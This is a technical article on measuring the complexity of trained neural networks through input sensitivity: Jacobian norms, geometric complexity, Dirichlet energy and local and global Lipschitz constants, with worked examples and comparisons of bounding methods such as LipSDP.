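# Input Jacobian Norms and Input Sensitivity as Measures of the Complexity of Trained Neural Networks

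## What input sensitivity is and why it might measure complexity

Input sensitivity is the amount by which a neural network's output changes when its input changes slightly. Researchers measure it on trained networks, mostly image classifiers, to gauge how complex a function the network has learned. The more the output changes, the more complex the function is considered to be, regardless of how many parameters the network has. Interest in input sensitivity comes from trying to explain why, among networks that fit their training data perfectly, some do well on new data and others do badly.

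### The network as a function

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, makes a convenient example. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so the input x is a list of 3,072 numbers. A classifier f turns that list into ten raw scores, one per class, which practitioners call logits. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

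$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The adjustable numbers inside f are its parameters, or weights, and training consists of changing them until the classifier labels the training photographs correctly.

The input Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, taken at one input x. For the logits of a CIFAR-10 classifier it has ten rows and 3,072 columns. The entry in the "cat" row and the column for one colour value gives the rate at which the cat score rises as that colour value rises. For a small change Δ to the photograph,

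$$f(x+\Delta) \approx f(x) + J(x)\,\Delta$$

and no other linear function of Δ approximates the network better close to x. The matrix generally differs from one photograph to the next. Its shape, though, depends only on the task. A network with a thousand weights and a network with a billion both have a 10 by 3,072 Jacobian, so a measurer can set the two side by side.

### Fitting the data and generalizing from them

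Training error is the share of training examples that the network misclassifies. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, contrast it with true risk, the probability that the network misclassifies a fresh example from the same source. Practitioners can't compute true risk directly, so they estimate it with the error on a held-out test set. The generalization gap is the difference between training error and true risk. A network with 100% training accuracy and 85% test accuracy has an estimated gap of 15 points. Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly, including any with a wrong label.

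Classical statistical learning theory ties the generalization gap to the capacity of a model class, the set of all functions that one architecture can express. Capacity is the ability of this set to fit arbitrary data. Its best-known measure is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. When capacity is small relative to the amount of data, the theory guarantees a small gap with high probability. The capacity of neural networks grows with the number of weights, which suggests the rule of thumb that a bigger network is more complex and will overfit, meaning that it will fit noise in the training examples that does not carry over to new ones.

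### Why counting parameters fails

The rule does badly in practice. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) trained 335,671 fully connected networks (every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next) with random settings. The networks had widths from 1 to 65,536 units, depths from 2 to 65 layers, five kinds of activation function and five optimizers. To separate generalization from the ability to fit the training data, they compared only networks that had reached 100% training accuracy, which left 2,160 on CIFAR-10. Few of these overfitted badly, and a network with the largest parameter count had the smallest generalization gap. It had roughly 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest network that could fit the data.

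Undertraining does not explain why the small networks generalized worse, because the network that generalized best had a training loss many orders of magnitude higher than others that generalized worse. However, the search favoured small configurations. It included only a few networks of the greatest width, all of them two layers deep, so there is less evidence about the widest networks. Novak and colleagues did not think that this had biased their findings.

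Parameter count also fails as a measure of complexity among networks of the same size. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard architectures on CIFAR-10 once with the true labels and once with random labels. The figures below come from runs without data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) or weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Inception is a convolutional network, and the MLP is a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 512 units.

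| Network | Parameters | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Inception | 1,649,402 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| MLP | 1,735,178 | true | 100% | 52.39% |
| MLP | 1,735,178 | random | 100% | 10.48% |

Four networks of nearly equal size have gaps of about 14, 90, 48 and 90 points. Only the labels changed in the random-label runs, so the architecture cannot explain the difference between the two Inception rows. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labelling of n examples in d dimensions. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, that is 103,072 parameters, a small network by current standards.

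A low parameter count does not guarantee low capacity either. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the functions sin(αx), a family with a single parameter, α. Increasing α makes the curve oscillate faster, without limit, and the family's VC dimension is infinite.

The measurements in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) are consistent with this. An estimate of effective dimension fell steadily as the networks grew wider or deeper, while their VC dimension rose. A classical measure based on spectral norms also rose, and was about a million times larger than the VC dimension. A complexity measure that does not use the parameter count is therefore not necessarily better than one that does.

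Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that none of this is peculiar to deep learning. His main example is a high-order polynomial, fitted with a penalty that grows with the order of each coefficient. If the data lie on a straight line, many settings of the coefficients pass through every point, but the penalty selects the line. In Wilson's tests, a 15th-order polynomial with this penalty did as well as or better than polynomials of order 2 and 15 without it, at every sample size and on all three problems. The extra coefficients did no harm because the fitting procedure used them only when the data required it. On this account, the function the procedure selects is what matters, and a parameter count gives no information about that.

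### Judging the function where the data lie

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, sort existing complexity measures by what they describe. Parameter counts and VC dimension describe all the functions an architecture could express. Norms of the weight matrices describe the one function that training produced, but they don't account for the data the function will be applied to. Dherin and colleagues wanted a measure of the learned function on a particular dataset, and the input Jacobian, evaluated at data points, provides one.

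An example from Novak and colleagues shows why a measure of complexity should take the data into account. The function x³ sin(x) looks far more complicated than the function x, but we should call it the simpler one if inputs always fall within 0.01 of zero. On that interval, x³ sin(x) stays between 0 and about 0.00000001, so it is practically constant, while x climbs steadily. The derivatives also reflect this difference. The slope of x is 1 everywhere, while the slope of x³ sin(x) never exceeds about 0.000004 in size on the interval, although it is about −1,000 at x = 10.

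Image classifiers are in a similar position. Realistic photographs occupy a thin region, called the data manifold, in the space of all possible lists of 3,072 numbers, nearly all of which would look like static. A network may be much more sensitive to small changes in static than in photographs, but only its behaviour on photographs affects its test error.

Novak and colleagues argue that low sensitivity is desirable in a network when the true rule for the task is itself insensitive to small perturbations. It is very hard to say in advance how many parameters the true rule for recognizing cats should have, but much easier to defend the claim that the rule is insensitive, since slightly changing a few pixels does not turn a cat into a truck. They found that low sensitivity correlated with a small generalization gap and read this as a sign that the assumption suits natural images. They warned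 that it may not hold for other tasks, such as weather forecasting.

Sterkenburg and colleagues would question this point. Mikhail Belkin, a theorist of interpolation, has proposed choosing the smoothest function among those that fit the data perfectly, which he presents as a form of Occam's razor. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems connect generalization to the simplicity of a class of functions, and say they know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single function. Calling a smooth function simple therefore makes the preference for it seem better justified than anyone has proved it to be. Novak and colleagues do cite theoretical work that bounds the generalization gap in terms of the Jacobian norm. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that norm-based bounds in general use the norm to single out a class of functions, and that these bounds are typically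 too loose to be informative once a network interpolates.

The objection seems right, though limited in scope. It makes low sensitivity a substantive assumption about the task, one that is plausible for photographs but needs experimental support in each case.

### Why ReLU networks make the Jacobian easy to interpret

Most of the networks in this literature use the ReLU activation, the function max(z, 0), which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A ReLU network alternates between multiplying by a weight matrix, usually adding constants as well, and applying ReLU to each result. For any given input, each hidden unit is therefore either on or off. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, call the full list of these states the activation pattern. Among inputs that share a pattern, each ReLU only multiplies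 by 1 or by 0, and the Jacobian of a network with L layers of weights is a plain product of matrices:

$$J(x) = W_L\,P_{L-1}\,W_{L-1}\cdots P_1\,W_1$$

Here the W's are the weight matrices, and each P is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The product stays the same until some unit switches. The input space therefore divides into regions, and within each region the network is exactly linear (plus a constant) and has a single Jacobian.

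The function f(x) = max(x, 0) − 2 max(x − 1, 0), for example, is a network with one input and two hidden units, and its slope depends on which units are on. Below 0 both units are off and the slope is 0. Between 0 and 1 only the first is on and the slope is 1. Above 1 both are on and the slope is 1 − 2 = −1. The slope jumps at 0 and 1 and is undefined there, but these boundaries take up no volume, so a measurement almost never lands on one. With smooth activations such as tanh, the Jacobian varies continuously and the same definition applies.

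The Jacobian at a point gives no information about how far the point's region extends. In the same example, the slope at x = 0.99 is 1, and following it to x = 2 predicts an output of 2. The true output is 0 because the slope reverses at x = 1.

Researchers have also measured complexity by counting the regions. The maximum number grows exponentially with depth, but Patel and Montúfar note that the weights that reach it typically occupy only a small part of the parameter space, and that randomly chosen weights usually give far fewer regions. Novak and colleagues counted how often units switched on or off along paths through shifted copies of an image. Across networks of different sizes, the count did not generally track the generalization gap, since a network with more units has more of them to switch. Patel and Montúfar instead average the density of region boundaries over the data distribution,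 so their measure, too, describes the function near the data. They prove that this average bounds how much the function varies there.

### The decisions a measurer has to take

Reporting a network's sensitivity as a number that someone else could reproduce requires five decisions, in this order.

1. Which norm? A 10 by 3,072 Jacobian has 30,720 entries, and a norm condenses them into one. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, measures the average response to random perturbations. The spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, measures the response in the worst direction. It leads on to Lipschitz constants, which *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) treats as the measure of worst-case sensitivity. At a single point the two norms of a ten-row matrix differ by a factor of at most √10, or about 3.2. Far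 larger differences appear once the worst case ranges over many inputs.

2. Which output? Novak and colleagues differentiated the probabilities and reported that the Jacobian of the logits predicted test performance less well, though they did not show those results. Dherin and colleagues differentiated the logits. The two choices can rank the same pair of networks differently.

3. Which points? Dherin and colleagues averaged over training examples, Novak and colleagues over test examples. Neither average requires labels. A measurer could also use points far from any data, which answers a different question.

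4. Which estimator? For ten outputs a computer can work out the whole Jacobian at a point exactly. For thousands of outputs that becomes expensive, and random sampling takes its place. For the largest stretch over the entire input space, Dherin and colleagues point out, only loose upper bounds are available for neural networks.

5. Compared with what? No threshold separates a sensitive network from an insensitive one, so a figure acquires meaning only beside the figure for another network. The two should share a task and an input scale, and they should fit their training data equally well, which is why Novak and colleagues set aside the networks that had not reached 100%. Comparisons across widths need particular care, because test error can fall, rise and fall again as a network grows, a pattern called double descent.

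## Average sensitivity: the Jacobian norm and geometric complexity

The Frobenius norm is the simplest norm of the input Jacobian to interpret. Multiplying its square by the variance of random noise in the input gives the average squared change in the output. Geometric complexity is the average of this squared norm over the training examples.

### Random noise in the input

Suppose someone adds noise to a photograph x by drawing, for each of its d colour values, an independent Gaussian number Δ_j with mean 0 and variance ε. For small ε, output i changes by about the sum of J_ij Δ_j over all j, where J_ij is the Jacobian entry in row i and column j. Squaring that sum and averaging over the noise gives

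$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_j J_{ij}\Delta_j\Big)^2\Big]=\sum_{j,j'}J_{ij}J_{ij'}\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta_j\Delta_{j'}]=\varepsilon\sum_j J_{ij}^2$$

The average of Δ_j Δ_j' is zero when j and j' differ, because the two numbers are independent, and ε when they coincide. Adding up the outputs gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x+\Delta)-f(x)\|^2\approx\varepsilon\,\|J(x)\|_F^2$$

Novak and colleagues use this derivation to justify using the Frobenius norm as a measure of average-case sensitivity. For example, if the squared norm is 400 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 per colour value (ε = 0.0001), the expected squared change in the output is 0.04, so the output typically moves by about 0.2.

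The derivation assumes that the noise in each coordinate is independent and has the same variance, but the noise need not be Gaussian. Real changes to a photograph violate this assumption, since dimming the light, for example, alters thousands of colour values together. The Frobenius norm therefore measures average sensitivity to perturbations that resemble static, and a network with a small norm could still respond strongly to a change in lighting.

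The Frobenius norm also averages sensitivity over many input directions. Suppose a Jacobian with 3,072 columns stretches one input direction by a factor of 10 and maps all the others to zero, so its squared Frobenius norm is 100. The noise has an expected squared length of 3,072ε and the output change has an expected squared length of 100ε, so noise is typically multiplied by √(100/3,072), or about 0.18. Someone who knew the sensitive direction could choose a perturbation that is multiplied by the full factor of 10.

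### The definition of geometric complexity

Dherin and colleagues define the geometric complexity of a network over a dataset D as

$$\mathrm{GC}(f,D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\|J(x)\|_F^2$$

Here f gives the logits, J is their input Jacobian and |D| is the number of examples. If we add noise of variance ε to a random training example, the expected squared change in the logits is about ε times the geometric complexity. The definition works for any differentiable model. *On residual network depth* (2025) applies it to residual networks, whose layers add a correction to their input instead of replacing it, and shows that, to first order, their geometric complexity is that of a base model plus a term that depends on a parameter λ.

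For a linear map f(x) = Ax + b, the Jacobian is A everywhere, so the geometric complexity is the squared Frobenius norm of A, whatever the dataset. This is the usual penalty on squared weights for linear models. A constant function has a geometric complexity of zero.

A ReLU network is linear within each region of input space, with a matrix A_i in region i. If n_i of the training examples fall in region i, then

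$$\mathrm{GC}(f,D)=\sum_i\frac{n_i}{|D|}\,\|A_i\|_F^2$$

Regions that contain no training example contribute nothing. Dherin and colleagues infer from this formula that a large enough batch gives a good estimate if its examples are spread across the regions in the same proportions as the full dataset. In a large network, though, most training images probably have a region to themselves, so no batch can reproduce those proportions, and the batch is just an ordinary random sample. Dherin and colleagues found considerable variance when computing geometric complexity on batches of 128.

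### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x), where

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

and a dataset with two points, (1, 1) and (1, −1).

At (1, 1), the hidden units receive 0.5 and 2. Both are on, so the Jacobian is W₂W₁, the identity matrix, and its squared norm is 2. At (1, −1), the hidden units receive 0.5 and −2, so the second is off. The Jacobian keeps its 1 in the top left corner and has zeros elsewhere, so its squared norm is 1. The geometric complexity is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5.

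Adding a third point at (−1, −1), where both units are off and the Jacobian is zero, would lower the geometric complexity from 1.5 to 1 without changing the network. Changing the weights need not alter it, because it depends only on the function and the data. For example, a network with identity matrices for W₁ and W₂ computes the same function, (max(x₁, 0), max(x₂, 0)), so its geometric complexity on the original two points is also 1.5, although its squared weights add up to 4 instead of 8.5.

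We can also check the noise formula on this example. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the nearest region boundary is ten standard deviations away, and the formula is practically exact. With a standard deviation of 1, the formula predicts an expected squared change of 2 at (1, 1) and 1 at (1, −1), but the true values are about 1.52 and 0.83, because noise this large often switches units on or off.

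### Arc length and Dirichlet energy

Averaging squared derivatives is a much older idea than neural networks. Dherin, Munn and Barrett (2021), in *The Geometric Occam's Razor Implicit in Deep Learning*, arrived at it by watching a network learn a curve. They trained a ReLU network with three layers of 300 units on ten data points with one input each. At every stage of training, the learned curve looked like the simplest one with that training error, although such a network can represent curves with thousands of linear pieces and seemed likely to overfit. By the end, the curve was about as long as the shortest path through the points.

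The length of the graph of f between −1 and 1 is the integral of √(1 + f′(x)²). For small z, √(1 + z) is approximately 1 + z/2, so

$$\int_{-1}^{1}\sqrt{1+f'(x)^2}\,dx\;\approx\;2+\frac12\int_{-1}^{1}f'(x)^2\,dx$$

The last term, half the integral of the squared slope, is the Dirichlet energy of f. When f has several inputs, the volume of the graph replaces its length, and the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian replaces the squared slope.

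Minimizing arc length and minimizing Dirichlet energy are not equivalent in general, though Dherin and colleagues later described them that way. The approximation linking the two is good only for gentle slopes. For the parabola x² between -1 and 1, the true length is about 2.96 and the approximation gives 3.33. For a jump of height 1 across a gap of width w, the length stays close to 1 as w shrinks, while the energy, 1/(2w), grows without limit. With one input, the simplest curve through a set of points is the same by either measure, since straight segments between neighbouring points minimize both. With more inputs, the surface of least area and the function of least energy generally differ.

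Functions that minimize Dirichlet energy for given boundary values are called harmonic. An example is the steady temperature in a metal plate whose edges are held at fixed temperatures. It has no hot or cold spots in the interior and varies no more than the edges require. Dherin and colleagues suggest that trained networks behave similarly, with the training data in the role of the edges.

The analogy has a weakness when there are three or more inputs, because a finite set of points hardly constrains a function the way an edge does. Consider a function that is zero except for a narrow cone of height 1 and radius r around one training point. Its slope inside the cone is 1/r, and the volume of the cone's base is proportional to r^d, so its energy is proportional to r^(d−2). This goes to zero as r does, and for images, with d in the thousands, it is already negligible at r = 0.1. A function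 made of such spikes can therefore fit any labels with almost no energy.

Karakasis and Sidiropoulos (2026), in *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products*, found the same problem in a different kind of model, a sum of a few terms that are each a product of one-variable functions, one per input coordinate. They derived an exact formula for the model's Dirichlet energy over the unit cube. The formula contains products over all the coordinates, which become exponentially small if most of the one-variable functions have a norm below 1. For example, a hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003. The model can then interpolate its training data with hardly any energy. In their experiments, penalizing the energy over the whole cube consistently pushed the model towards such solutions, with the energy concentrated around the training points.

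This shows that low energy over the whole input space doesn't guarantee a sensible function. It doesn't show that gradient descent leads neural networks to spikes, and the curve-fitting experiment suggests that gradient descent doesn't do this when the network has one input.

### The average over the data distribution

Geometric complexity weights the squared derivatives by where the data lie instead of spreading them evenly over space. If p(x) is the probability density of the data, the corresponding integral is

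$$\int\|J(x)\|_F^2\;p(x)\,dx$$

Dherin and colleagues call this integral the theoretical geometric complexity and the average over a dataset the empirical geometric complexity. They describe the empirical version as an unbiased estimator, meaning that its expected value over random datasets equals the integral.

That is true for a function fixed before anyone draws the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded quantities, the average over 50,000 independent examples lies within 0.6% of B of the true value with 95% probability. Here B is the largest value the squared norm can take. If a few inputs have enormous Jacobians, B may be far above the typical value, and the guarantee is weak. The points must also be random draws. Ten evenly spaced points from −1 to 1 give an average squared slope of 1.63 for the parabola, against 1.33 for the whole interval, because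 they include both ends, where the parabola is steepest.

A trained network does not satisfy the condition, because it was fitted to the same examples used in the average. Its Jacobian could be small at those examples and larger at new ones, just as training error is usually lower than test error. Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo (2023), in *A Margin-based Multiclass Generalization Bound via Geometric Complexity*, show that the two versions are comparable for functions with a bounded rate of change. It is safer to compute the average on held-out examples as well and report both.

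### Variants that go by similar names

Several averages of this kind appear in the literature, and their differences are easy to overlook. Dherin and colleagues describe Novak and colleagues' measure as very close to the theoretical geometric complexity, although Novak and colleagues use probabilities instead of logits and do not square the norm. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, average the spectral norm over the training set and incorrectly call the result "equivalent to Geometric Complexity".

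The last column of the table applies each definition to the worked example, treating the example's two outputs as logits and its two points as the data.

| Work | Output | Where | Norm | Squared | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novak and colleagues | probabilities | test points | Frobenius | no | 0.39 |
| Dherin and colleagues, 2021 | network output | training points | Frobenius | yes, then halved | 0.75 |
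| Dherin and colleagues, 2022 | logits | training points | Frobenius | yes | 1.5 |
| Munn and colleagues | logits | a dataset, or the data distribution | Frobenius | yes | 1.5 |
| Khromov and Singh | logits | training points | spectral | no | 1 |
| *On residual network depth* | model output | a dataset | Frobenius | yes | 1.5 |
| Karakasis and Sidiropoulos | model output | the whole unit cube | Frobenius | yes | 2 |

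The factor of one half does not affect comparisons within a single study, because it halves every value. Other differences, such as squaring the norm before averaging, can reverse a comparison. Suppose network A has a Jacobian norm of 2 at each of two points, while network B has norms of 0 and 3. B appears less sensitive by the average norm (1.5 against 2 for A) but more sensitive by the average squared norm (4.5 against 4). The average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance of the norm across examples, so squaring gives more weight to sensitivity concentrated on a few inputs.

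Replacing the Frobenius norm with the spectral norm can also change how networks rank. A Jacobian that scales ten directions by a factor of 1 has a squared Frobenius norm of 10 and a spectral norm of 1, while one that scales a single direction by a factor of 2 has values of 4 and 2. For the same outputs and points, the geometric complexity is never smaller than the square of the average spectral norm.

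Dherin and colleagues say they used the Jacobian of the logits at the training points so that they could prove that ordinary training keeps geometric complexity low. That is a good reason, but it isn't evidence that this choice predicts test performance best. Researchers who penalize the Jacobian have also tried other norms. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) compares the Frobenius, spectral and infinity norms with the two-to-infinity norm. For a classifier, the two-to-infinity norm is the length of the Jacobian's longest row, which is the sensitivity of the most sensitive output.

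Whether the norm is squared therefore belongs in any report of a figure, along with the choices of norm, output and points.

### What an average at the data points misses

The average uses derivatives only at the data points, so a function can change drastically between them without affecting the average. Munn and colleagues give the example of a ramp that is 0 below x = 0, equal to x between 0 and 1, and 1 from there on. If all the data lie below 0 or above 1, the geometric complexity is zero, although the function separates the two groups. It would still be zero if the ramp were a thousand times steeper. A classifier that is confident about two well-separated classes may look much like this, flat on each class and steep in between.

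Munn and colleagues rule such cases out by assuming that the data distribution satisfies a Poincaré inequality. This requires a constant C such that, for every function u with a single output,

$$\mathrm{Var}(u)\le C\;\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla u\|^2$$

where both the variance and the average of the squared gradient are over the data distribution. Under this condition, a function with small derivatives where the data lie must be nearly constant across the data. For a standard Gaussian distribution the inequality holds with C = 1. For a finite set of separate points no C works, because a function can be flat near each point and still take different values at different points. The training set alone therefore never satisfies the assumption, and the argument has to go through the distribution behind it.

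For images, Munn and colleagues argue that one can morph any picture smoothly into another, so the distribution has no gaps. It is debatable whether the distribution actually produces the intermediate pictures, such as those of a cat turning into a truck. Even if it does, C may be huge. Suppose two equally common classes are joined by a bridge one unit long that contains 0.1% of the data. A function that climbs from 0 to 1 across the bridge has a variance of about 0.25 and an average squared slope of 0.001, so C must be at least about 250. When C is this large, low geometric complexity only weakly limits how much the function varies.

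Karakasis and Sidiropoulos address the gaps by integrating the squared norm over a small cube around each training point. As the cubes widen, the measure gradually extends from the data points to the whole space. These integrals can be computed exactly for their model. They consider the exact energy over the whole space intractable for a neural network with many inputs, so one would have to sample points in the cubes.

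The average also omits second-order change, the rate at which the Jacobian varies. For example, the function 0.05‖x − x₀‖² with 3,072 inputs has a Jacobian of zero at x₀, so the noise formula predicts no change there. But noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per coordinate has a squared length of about 31, which raises the output by about 1.5. Each coordinate contributes only about 0.0005, but all the contributions are positive and there are thousands of them.

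In a ReLU network, second-order change happens only at the boundaries between regions. Novak and colleagues considered measuring it by summing the differences between successive Jacobians along a path through input space. This took too much computation on densely sampled paths, which is one reason they counted how often units switched on or off instead. The count weights every switch equally. In the worked example, moving from (1, 1) to (1, −1) switches off one unit and changes the Jacobian by a matrix of norm 1. If the second diagonal entry of W₂ were 0.0005 instead of 0.5, the count would still be one, but the change in the Jacobian would have norm 0.001.

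## Worst-case sensitivity: local and global Lipschitz constants

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it stretches the distance between two inputs. It measures the strongest response a network can give, which an average of squared Jacobian norms can miss if only a few inputs or directions produce it. In symbols,

$$L(f)=\sup_{x\neq y}\frac{\|f(x)-f(y)\|}{\|x-y\|}$$

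where the supremum, sup, is the smallest number that no ratio exceeds. If x and y range over the whole input space, this is the global Lipschitz constant. If they range only over a region, such as a small ball around one photograph, it is a local Lipschitz constant, which can never exceed the global one.

### From distances to derivatives

The constant is also the supremum of the Jacobian's spectral norm:

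$$L(f)=\sup_x\|J(x)\|_2$$

*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) uses Rademacher's theorem, by which a function with a finite Lipschitz constant has a Jacobian at almost every point, to show that this constant equals the supremum of ‖J(x)‖₂ over inputs x. The constant cannot be larger than the supremum because, on each short step along the straight line from x to y, the output moves by at most the spectral norm of the Jacobian times the length of the step. The ratio of output distance to input distance between x and y is therefore at most the largest norm along the line. The constant cannot be smaller because a short step from x in the direction that J(x) stretches most gives a ratio of about ‖J(x)‖₂.

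Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, extend the equality to local constants and to functions with kinks. They state it for any open region, but it can fail if the straight line between two inputs leaves the region, which cannot happen in a ball. For example, take the earlier ramp, which climbs from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, and let the region be all inputs below 0 or above 1. The slope is zero throughout the region, yet two inputs on either side of the gap can give a ratio close to 1.

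For a ReLU network, the global Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian across its linear regions. The worked example for geometric complexity, with W₁ = diag(0.5, 2) and W₂ = diag(2, 0.5), has four regions, whose Jacobians are the identity, diag(1, 0), diag(0, 1) and the zero matrix. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore 1.

Software can return a wrong Jacobian exactly on a boundary between regions. Jordan and Dimakis write the function x as 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its slope is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, so it computes a slope of 2 at x = 0. They prove that the networks for which this can happen occupy zero volume in weight space.

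### Why exact computation is out of reach

With n hidden units there can be up to 2ⁿ activation patterns, and any of them might have the largest norm. Scaman and Virmaux prove that finding the exact constant is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with two layers of weights, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. If the network has one output that sums its n hidden units, the squared norm of the Jacobian is σᵀW₁W₁ᵀσ, where σ is the vector of zeros and ones showing which units are on. When W₁ has full row rank, every pattern occurs at some input, so finding the constant means maximizing a quadratic function over the corners of an n-dimensional cube, which is known to be NP-hard.

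Lipschitz constants are also hard to approximate. Jordan and Dimakis show this for input changes measured by their largest absolute coordinate or by the sum of their absolute coordinates. Under the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about computation, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of these constants within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network.

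They therefore accept exponential time in the worst case. Their method, LipMIP, gives each hidden unit a variable that must equal 0 or 1, adds linear inequalities that tie it to the sign of the unit's input, and passes the problem to a standard mixed-integer programming solver. It finds the exact local constant of a single-output network in these two norms, and the formulation extends to several outputs. If the solver is stopped early, it still gives a valid upper bound. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, points out that integer programming also avoids the inaccuracies that kinks introduce into other estimates. Jordan and Dimakis think LipMIP is unlikely to scale to the largest image classifiers, and they value it mainly for checking faster estimates against exact values.

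### A lower and an upper bound

For larger networks, researchers bracket the constant:

$$\max_{x\in S}\|J(x)\|_2\;\le\;L(f)\;\le\;\|W_1\|_2\,\|W_2\|_2\cdots\|W_L\|_2$$

The left side is the empirical Lipschitz lower bound, the largest spectral norm of the input Jacobian over a finite set of points S. The upper bound on the right holds because each weight matrix stretches the difference between two inputs by at most a factor of its spectral norm, and ReLU never stretches it.

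The upper bound can be extremely loose. For example, suppose a network stacks ten blocks, each computing ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x)) with the two diagonal matrices above. The first block sets negative coordinates to zero and leaves positive ones alone, and the other nine change nothing further, so the network's true Lipschitz constant is 1. But each matrix has a spectral norm of 2, so the upper bound is 4 per block and 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 for the network. The bound is loose because W₁ doubles the second coordinate and W₂ doubles the first, but the product of norms treats both doublings as if they acted on the same coordinate.

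Scaman and Virmaux show that the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms equals the network's Lipschitz constant only if each activation layer maps the most stretched output direction of one matrix onto the input direction that the next matrix stretches most. If these directions are random and each matrix stretches one direction far more than the rest, the product is too large by a factor of about π for every activation layer, or about 100 for a network with five weight matrices. They call this the best improvement one can hope for from correcting the misalignment. In their experiments, they fitted networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer to 15,000 points from a random smooth function. Because the networks had only two inputs, they could find the Lipschitz constant almost exactly with a grid search.

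| Layers | Largest norm over the data | Grid search | Product of layer norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.36 | 6.56 | 33.04 |
| 5 | 6.77 | 7.1 | 134.4 |
| 7 | 5.4 | 6.51 | 294.6 |
| 10 | 10.04 | 17.1 | 19,248 |

From four layers to ten, the product grew more than 500-fold, while the Lipschitz constant grew less than threefold. The Jacobian norm over the data was also off by as much as 41%, but it had the right order of magnitude.

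Khromov and Singh note that standard attention layers, the main component of transformers, have no finite global Lipschitz constant when inputs are unrestricted, so they report only the lower bound for vision transformers.

### Tighter upper bounds

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced LipSDP, which uses more information about the activation function. If the input of a ReLU unit changes by a, its output changes by some b between 0 and a, so b(a − b) ≥ 0. For a network with one hidden layer, LipSDP looks for the smallest ρ, and a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 for each unit, such that

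$$\rho\,\|\Delta x\|^2-\|W_2\,b\|^2\;\ge\;2\sum_i\lambda_i\,b_i(a_i-b_i),\qquad a=W_1\Delta x$$

for every Δx and every b. In the actual network the right side is never negative, so the output changes by at most √ρ times the length of Δx. The search is a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem for which solvers find the global optimum.

For the block above, λ = (4, 0.25) and ρ = 1 satisfy the condition, because the left side minus the right side equals (Δx₁ − 2b₁)² + (Δx₂ − b₂/2)². The bound is exactly 1 for one block, and multiplying the bounds for all the blocks gives 1 for the stack.

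LipSDP can still be loose, because its bound must hold for every activation function with slopes between 0 and 1. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The identity function is also allowed, and using it in place of ReLU turns the network into 2x, so LipSDP cannot give a bound below 2. This example also weakens a comparison by Fazlyab and colleagues, who judged tightness against the norm of the product matrix W_L⋯W₁. They took this norm to be a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, but here the norm is 2 and the constant is 1.

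A version that couples pairs of units is unsound because it assumes that the difference between two units' outputs obeys the same inequality as a single unit's output. If both inputs rise by 1 while one unit is on and the other stays off, the difference between the inputs does not change but the difference between the outputs changes by 1, which violates the inequality. Only the versions with one weight per unit or per layer are sound.

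Network size is the main limitation. On a nine-core processor, the version with one weight per unit took 5 seconds for a single hidden layer of 500 units and about 12 minutes for 3,000. Fazlyab and colleagues handled 50,000 units in about 12 minutes, but only by splitting a 500-layer network into pieces of five layers and multiplying the pieces' bounds, which brings back some of the looseness of the product bound. For comparison, a single convolutional layer with 64 channels on a CIFAR-10 image has 65,536 units.

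Later methods avoid the large program. ECLipsE-Fast, which Syed and Hu (2025) describe in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, goes through the layers in order and sets the weights by a formula, with one weight per layer. Syed and Hu found that the formula's choice is not optimal in general. They derived a family of alternatives, one of which sets a separate weight for each unit from the row sums of a matrix. For a single block, the methods give these values:

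| Bound | Value |
|---|---|
| True constant | 1 |
| LipSDP, one weight per unit | 1 |
| Syed and Hu, weights from row sums | 1 |
| LipSDP, one weight per layer | 2.125 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 2.87 |
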